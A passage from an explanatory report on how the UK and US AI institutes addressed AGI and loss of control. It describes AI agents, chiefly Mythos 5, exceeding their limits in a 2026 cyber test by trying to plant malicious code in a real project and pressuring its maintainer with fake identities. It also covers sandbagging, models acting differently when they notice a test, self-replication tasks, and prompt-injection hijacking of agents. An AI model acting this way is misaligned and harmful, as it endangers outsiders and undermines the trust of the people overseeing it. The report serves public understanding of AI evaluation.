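The measurements were much more specific. For most of them, the institute gave each model ten attempts at every task.

| What the institute tested | Early result | Later result |
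|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber task that AI could complete alone | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models, summer 2025 |

The last row, on whether models can copy themselves to other computers, is the most relevant to loss of control. The institute used 11 tasks from RepliBench, its own set of tests, which cover four stages: obtaining the model's trained parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model to another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled with the last two stages.

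A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model could escape 60% of the time. A system with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and in a real escape it would also have to avoid detection. The tasks were also easier than their real equivalents, and they tested whether a model could do these things when told to, not whether it would try unprompted.

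The institute also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test and could lead testers to pass a dangerous model. Some models could sandbag when researchers asked them to. To check whether any did so unprompted, the institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute acknowledged that the monitor could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in what the model wrote.

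On loss of control in general, the institute wrote that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible" outcome, and that many experts took this possibility seriously. In 2023, officials had called this danger hypothetical and hotly disputed. The institute still called it uncertain but no longer mentioned the dispute.

Ministers presented the report as a corrective to exaggeration, and the UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) described it as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". The institute planned regular editions, but no further edition had appeared by late October 2026. Some of the report's figures are now out of date. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

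### What happened in the July 2026 test?

The December report found no evidence of models trying to escape control unprompted, but an incident in the institute's own tests seven months later came much closer to that. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations while trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network.

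The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

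The testers had made this easier by deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, as was common in such tests. They had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted limits. But the institute pointed out that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

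By this report's definition, the incident was not a loss of control, because staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They might not have been able to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere as quickly. The agents had begun acting three days before anyone noticed, and nobody had been monitoring them live. The institute described the action as "unsanctioned" and used neither "AGI" nor "loss of control" in its public summary.

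The UK institute had anticipated some of this. In May it published a report on whether AI would become harder to oversee, and a week before the incident it announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

### Did the model know that its target was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it targeted were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information would have prevented the attack. If not, the institute had found misalignment, since AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes staying within the limits people have set for it.

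Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who work at the institute, tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without an internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack and made edited versions that added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each version, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

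After about four additions, the model was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers called this a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. Lack of ability probably does not explain these errors, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. The researchers suspected that training had favoured finishing the task,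 but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

They then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including all three of the newer Anthropic models, did so in at most 1% of runs.

That looks like progress, but the researchers were not confident that it was. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. The newer models may have learned better behaviour, or they may have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs it said that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently in a real system.

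The findings also concern only hacking challenges and rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model describes its situation as simulated, a description that Mythos 5 had applied to a real person.

The institute worked closely with Anthropic on the inquiry, and each published its own analysis on 23 October. METR was to carry out an independent review. The institute relies on Anthropic's goodwill for access to its models, and Cavanaugh and Singer note that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models. The institute still published results in which an Anthropic model came out worst.

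### How has the wording changed?

| Document | AGI | Loss of control or misalignment | Forecast or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, November 2023 | Not used to explain loss of control | Overseers can no longer constrain a system | Plans for measurement |
| Third progress report, February 2024 | Only in Irving's biography | Autonomous systems that might copy themselves or deceive people | Plans for measurement |
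| Fourth progress report, May 2024 | Absent | Absent | Early results, and a guess that agents may improve quickly |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | Used by the alignment team in explaining it | Harmful autonomous action that is not under human control | Plans for research |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | "Plausible"; defined by most cognitive tasks | Unintended behaviour, at worst with irreversible loss of control | Measurement; disclaims forecasting |
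| Incident report, August 2026 | Absent | "Unsanctioned" action | Account of an event, with a warning that more may follow |
| Alignment investigation, October 2026 | Not part of its findings | A model fails to act as intended or respect limits | Measurement, with concerns about future models |

Over three years the institute moved from discussing abilities that might one day be dangerous to reporting behaviour it had seen. AGI remained a minor topic throughout, and the nature of the work is enough to explain why. Testers can count how often a model attacks an outsider, but no single score shows that a system matches people across most cognitive tasks. A finding about Mythos 5 is also valid whether or not anyone considers the model an AGI.

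None of these documents links its wording to the 2023 criticism of the taskforce. The closest is Donelan's remark about "polarising" risks, which she published within weeks of The Citizens' investigation and the open letter to Sunak. But she did not mention the taskforce's critics, and scientists had been arguing about those risks for years. The institute's leaders do not appear to have publicly explained how they choose their terms.

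### What have ministers said?

Ministers have borrowed the institute's language. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Both claims closely match the Trends Report. The briefing notes that Conservative and Labour governments have both acknowledged the risk and supported efforts to reduce it.

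Narayan kept the AI brief when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July he said nations had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it". This concern about power does not depend on AGI either. Cavanaugh and Singer explain that a few American and Chinese companies control the most advanced systems, and Britain cannot be sure on what terms it will be able to use them.

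The incident became public two weeks after Burnham took office. By the end of November he had read MPs part of the institute's letter on the growing risks. The letter's warning about human control, though heavily qualified, was a prediction, and the institute had avoided making one in its Trends Report a year earlier.

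## What has the US institute said about AGI?

The US institute has published tests of AI models and guidance on how to test them, with very little about AGI in either. Under Biden, it wrote mostly about misuse and national security. Under Trump, it kept most of that work but lost the word "safety" from its name. Since autumn 2026, it has called all AI "super intelligence", which makes its documents seem far more focused on AGI than they are.

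### What did it publish under Biden?

In May 2024, a month after Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, the institute published its strategy. Kelly's staff started from the principles that the benefits of AI depend on safety and that safety depends on science. They wanted to deal with practical obstacles, such as the lack of standard measures for frontier models and poorly developed methods of testing them. People could have supported this programme whether they expected AGI within five years or thought it was a fantasy.

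The White House came closer to addressing loss of control. Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they might pose, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction, helping them carry out cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

In a national security memorandum a year later, Biden told the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. These instructions covered something like loss of control, and they applied whether or not anyone thought a model was an AGI.

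The institute's main guidance for companies dealt only with misuse. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. It advised developers to work out in advance how people might abuse a planned model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once they had that risk under control. Because misuse involves a person abusing a model, the guidance didn't cover a model that deceived its own developers. The focus on misuse doesn't show what the staff thought of that possibility, since Biden's order had asked for guidance on misuse, among other topics.

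The joint tests with the British institute are a better guide to the staff's priorities. NIST announced one of them as a "joint pre-deployment" evaluation, meaning the testers had access before the public did. The two institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models on biological knowledge, hacking, and software and AI development, and they also tested Claude's safeguards.

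The results were specific and fairly modest. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. To test AI development skills, the American testers asked the models to make other machine learning programs faster or more accurate.

Only that last test clearly relates to Christiano's main worries, which are deceptive models and automated AI research. A model that is good at improving other models brings automated research closer. But none of the four subjects covered whether a model would deceive its testers.

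The simplest explanation is that Raimondo hired Christiano to test for national security dangers, and the institute did so. The tests were also early ones, and staff had to prepare and run them in the short time before each model's release. Christiano may have wanted to go further, but nothing he published while he ran the tests shows it. The institute's public work in 2024 would have looked much the same under a biosecurity specialist with no interest in AGI.

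### How close did the institute come to closing in 2025?

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Kelly left in early February. A few days later Vice-President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation, the period after hiring when the government can fire people most easily. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was only a year old, so the cuts could have ended its testing without a formal closure. The institute survived, and by the autumn it was publishing some of its most detailed evaluations. The administration was firing probationary staff across the government, so the planned cuts had nothing specifically to do with AGI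 or effective altruism.

In March, Wired reported a change in the agreement between NIST and the outside members of the institute's research consortium. The old agreement listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills that members might contribute. The new one omitted all three and included a request that members prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped a request for tools to trace where online content came from.

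Wired found that NIST had changed the terms on which outside researchers worked with it. People often describe this as an order to stop talking about AI safety, which overstates the finding. As reported, the agreement didn't forbid researchers to use the old words, and it wasn't addressed to the institute's own employees. Still, a university that hoped to keep working with NIST would clearly hesitate to propose a project on fairness.

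The change also affected a different group from the one that critics of effective altruism had in mind. Two of the three deleted terms, "fairness" and "responsible AI", are used mainly by researchers who study present harms such as discrimination, and the third covers both groups. The reported deletions did not include "AGI", "existential risk" or "loss of control".

### What did CAISI have to do?

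On 3 June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed "under the guise of" national security (CDO Magazine, *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

It is hard to see which standards Lutnick meant, since the institute never had the power to regulate anyone. He also kept national security as its main focus. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that, after the change, the Commerce Department indicated much of the work would continue, including tests of American and foreign systems.

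Lutnick gave the centre its most prominent task when he made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, but Biden's memorandum had already given the institute that role in almost the same words. The new tasks were commercial and geopolitical. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists assessing international competition and the adoption of foreign AI. The centre also had to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

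The White House added to this list on 23 July, when it published America's AI Action Plan. The plan set the centre or NIST as a whole several tasks:

- testing frontier models for national security risks, together with the companies that built them
- studying Chinese models, including whether they repeated the Communist Party's positions
- developing the science of measuring AI
- helping the government and industry to prepare for AI incidents

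The plan also gave the centre a part in a research programme on AI control, interpretability and making models more robust, to be led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. People worried about losing control of AI had wanted much of this research for years. The White House justified the programme by the need for predictable systems in defence and other high-stakes work, so an official could support it without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

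### What did Kratsios mean by "x-risk evals"?

The day after the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, spoke to the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. He complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it "a safety model evaluation agency". He said "we kind of lost our way there" when NIST began to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests related to existential risk.

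This is a misleading description of the published tests, which covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards. People who fear extinction care about such tests, especially the biological ones, but so do security agencies. Under the plan released a day earlier, the centre was to keep testing for national security dangers. Kratsios may have known of unpublished work by the institute, but FedScoop's account of his remarks includes no example and doesn't mention Christiano or effective altruism.

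Kratsios's proposal was more reasonable. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics" and define what a good evaluation looks like. Companies could then run as many as they wanted, and he thought each industry should set its own requirements. He said in remarks that MeriTalk also reported that it wasn't the government's role to write them for finance, for example. This resembles Divyansh Kaushik's advice in 2024 that the institute should keep to NIST's methods.

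The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to run the tests while the standards are still being written, and a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. In the end, the centre worked on methods and also kept evaluating models, beginning with Chinese ones about two months after the speech.

Institute staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman described the work on methods in a blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They wrote that many evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". They gave the example of a model's score on mathematics problems. The score measures accuracy on those problems, but people treat it as a measure of mathematical reasoning, which may be something else. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity.

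Keller and colleagues' argument applies especially strongly to AGI, though they don't mention AGI or loss of control. "Matching people across most intellectual work" is a much broader idea than mathematical reasoning, and no test measures it directly. They also ask how well measures of "general-purpose problem solving" predict performance on particular tasks. A laboratory that can't yet answer that question has a good scientific reason not to announce whether a model is an AGI.

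They also raise the question of how well tests run before a model's release predict what happens afterwards, which matters to the dispute over catastrophic risks. Critics of the institute had asked much the same thing since 2023. The centre's own researchers were now listing it as an unsolved problem, under an administration that wanted measurement rather than "x-risk evals".

### What did the centre measure in Chinese models?

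The centre published its first large evaluation of Chinese models at the end of September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

| What the centre tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking |
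| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

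The hijacking test is the nearest of these to loss of control, though the user loses control of the AI agent to another person. An agent that reads someone's email might come across a message with hidden instructions from an attacker and obey them. In the centre's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

These tests measure security, price and political slant, which a government department might want to know about before buying a product. None of them requires a view about AGI. They do reflect the Commerce Department's commercial interests, because it promotes American exports and benefits when American products win. That's a reason to check the methods, which the centre published with the results, but it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

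The centre then evaluated other Chinese systems. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai that summer. It also continued to work with the British institute, on a joint exercise, after both had dropped "safety" from their names. The international network to which both belong began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, but it has also dropped the word and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

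### Why did it stop publishing results in 2026?

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

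The AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article, and the centre's assessment of it is on NIST's website. In October and November the centre also published guidance for companies and a draft on testing methods. The reported halt seems to have affected work on leading American models much more than work on Chinese ones, and results more than guidance.

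Two members of Congress commented on the centre, but neither asked for its opinion on AGI. Senator Budd, a Republican, defended its reports as useful to American companies. Khanna, a Democrat, was concerned about the centre's lack of a director and about gaps in how it assessed the safety of Chinese models, according to the headline of the August news release carried by Targeted News Service.

The administration has explained very little. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but it mentioned a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records of the administration's voluntary testing framework. But officials then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses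 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

National security is the most obvious possible reason for the halt. In the same month, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Criminals might learn from a detailed public report on such a model which system to steal or jailbreak, and which kinds of target it attacks best. A foreign government could also learn from it how far ahead American companies were.

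But this argument applies to only some of the information. The centre could publish a model's overall score and keep the methods secret, or delay a report until companies had repaired the weaknesses. AI companies publish scores for their own models, and the British institute reported in October on the misconduct of Mythos 5, one of the two models that had been under export controls. Publishing nothing about American models also protects their makers from embarrassment, as critics of the White House's growing role feared. Without a public explanation, nobody outside the government can tell which motive mattered more.

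The halt makes the public record harder to interpret. If the centre published nothing about a model escaping human control before June 2026, that was weak evidence that it had found no such case, but publishing nothing after June is hardly evidence at all.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill on 25 June. The bill would make the centre permanent by writing it into law, and would authorise its funding.

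### When did the centre become CAISSI?

The centre's newest name, CAISSI, came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) required all executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and was last updated on 30 September, is now titled *Super intelligence*, although one of its main links is still to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The centre was using its new name by 12 October, when Reuters reported that three of its officials would move to the White House.

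Trump said he replaced the term "artificial intelligence" because it undersold the technology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that current systems "do much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence. Trump has also called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. A spam filter and a program that decides who gets a loan both meet that definition.

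A more demanding definition may be coming. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The adviser, Kratsios, had objected a year earlier to NIST's running "x-risk evals". The deadline passed on 28 November, and Giella was still quoting the old definition a week later.

This would make it harder for the centre to warn that a company was close to building a machine beyond human ability, because the natural word for such a machine would already mean any AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for models near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", so the same document could mean different things in Washington and Sacramento.

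### Did the work change with the name?

The centre's list of tasks barely changed. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reproduced part of the June 2025 version. Under that version, the centre was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory "and other NIST organizations" to help industry develop voluntary standards. The current version replaces the laboratory with "NIST staff" and "AI" with "SI". In both versions, the centre's tasks include measuring and improving the security of these systems.

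The most important new work in autumn 2026 concerned AI agents that act without instructions, and it began before the change of name. Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained in *AI Incident Management*, at a NIST workshop that May, that the White House had asked in its AI Action Plan for preparations in case AI systems failed. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. The workshop report covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

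In October the centre published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator.

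This is the closest the centre has come to discussing loss of control in its own words, though its definition covers less serious incidents than that phrase usually does. A control incident would count even if operators stopped the agent within a minute. The British institute's incident of July 2026 would probably qualify, because the agents attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to. The hijacking of agents in the DeepSeek tests would not, because the agents were following an attacker's instructions.

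The definition also avoids several arguments about AGI, including how intelligent the agent is, whether it has goals of its own, and whether it "wanted" to escape. An investigator needs to establish only what the operator allowed and what the agent did. That makes the definition much easier to use than one based on a machine's intentions, but it puts a minor breach and the start of a catastrophe in the same category. The agencies recognised this and left a scale of severity for later work.

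The centre's next project returned to misuse. On 24 November it asked for comments, due by 22 February 2027, on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference that an AI system makes to what a person can do, and RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks was a test of this kind. The House Science Committee had complained in 2023 about weak methods in this kind of research, so the draft is a fairly direct, though late, response.

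### What were staff told not to say?

No known instruction told the institute's staff to avoid the subject of AGI. The three best-documented restrictions on its words had other targets.

| Restriction | Whom it covered | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Revised research agreement, March 2025 | Outside members of the consortium | Removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted |
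| Reported halt in publication, June 2026 | The centre | Public reports on leading models' capabilities |
| Executive order, September 2026 | All executive departments and agencies | The term "artificial intelligence" in official, non-statutory documents |

Only the halt in publication could have suppressed a finding about loss of control, and it would have suppressed findings about hacking too. The other two changes were to terminology. In April 2025, staff could still study whether a model deceives its testers if they called the work security, and in October 2026 they could still do so if they called the model SI.

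The mandate determined what the institute's staff worked on. Nobody has ever asked the institute to forecast AGI or to decide whether a model had reached it. Biden's officials asked about autonomous malicious behaviour, and Lutnick's told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks". A danger that depends on a future AGI is hard to demonstrate, so that instruction probably did more to keep AGI out of the institute's work than any rule about vocabulary.

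The centre's mandate to address demonstrable risks soon came to cover loss of control. After agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, uninstructed behaviour was a demonstrable risk, and the centre could write about it within its mandate.

The restrictions did not stop Christiano from publishing his own estimates, in September 2026, of the risk of losing control of AI. He was still advising the institute at the time, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The institute itself has published no such estimate.
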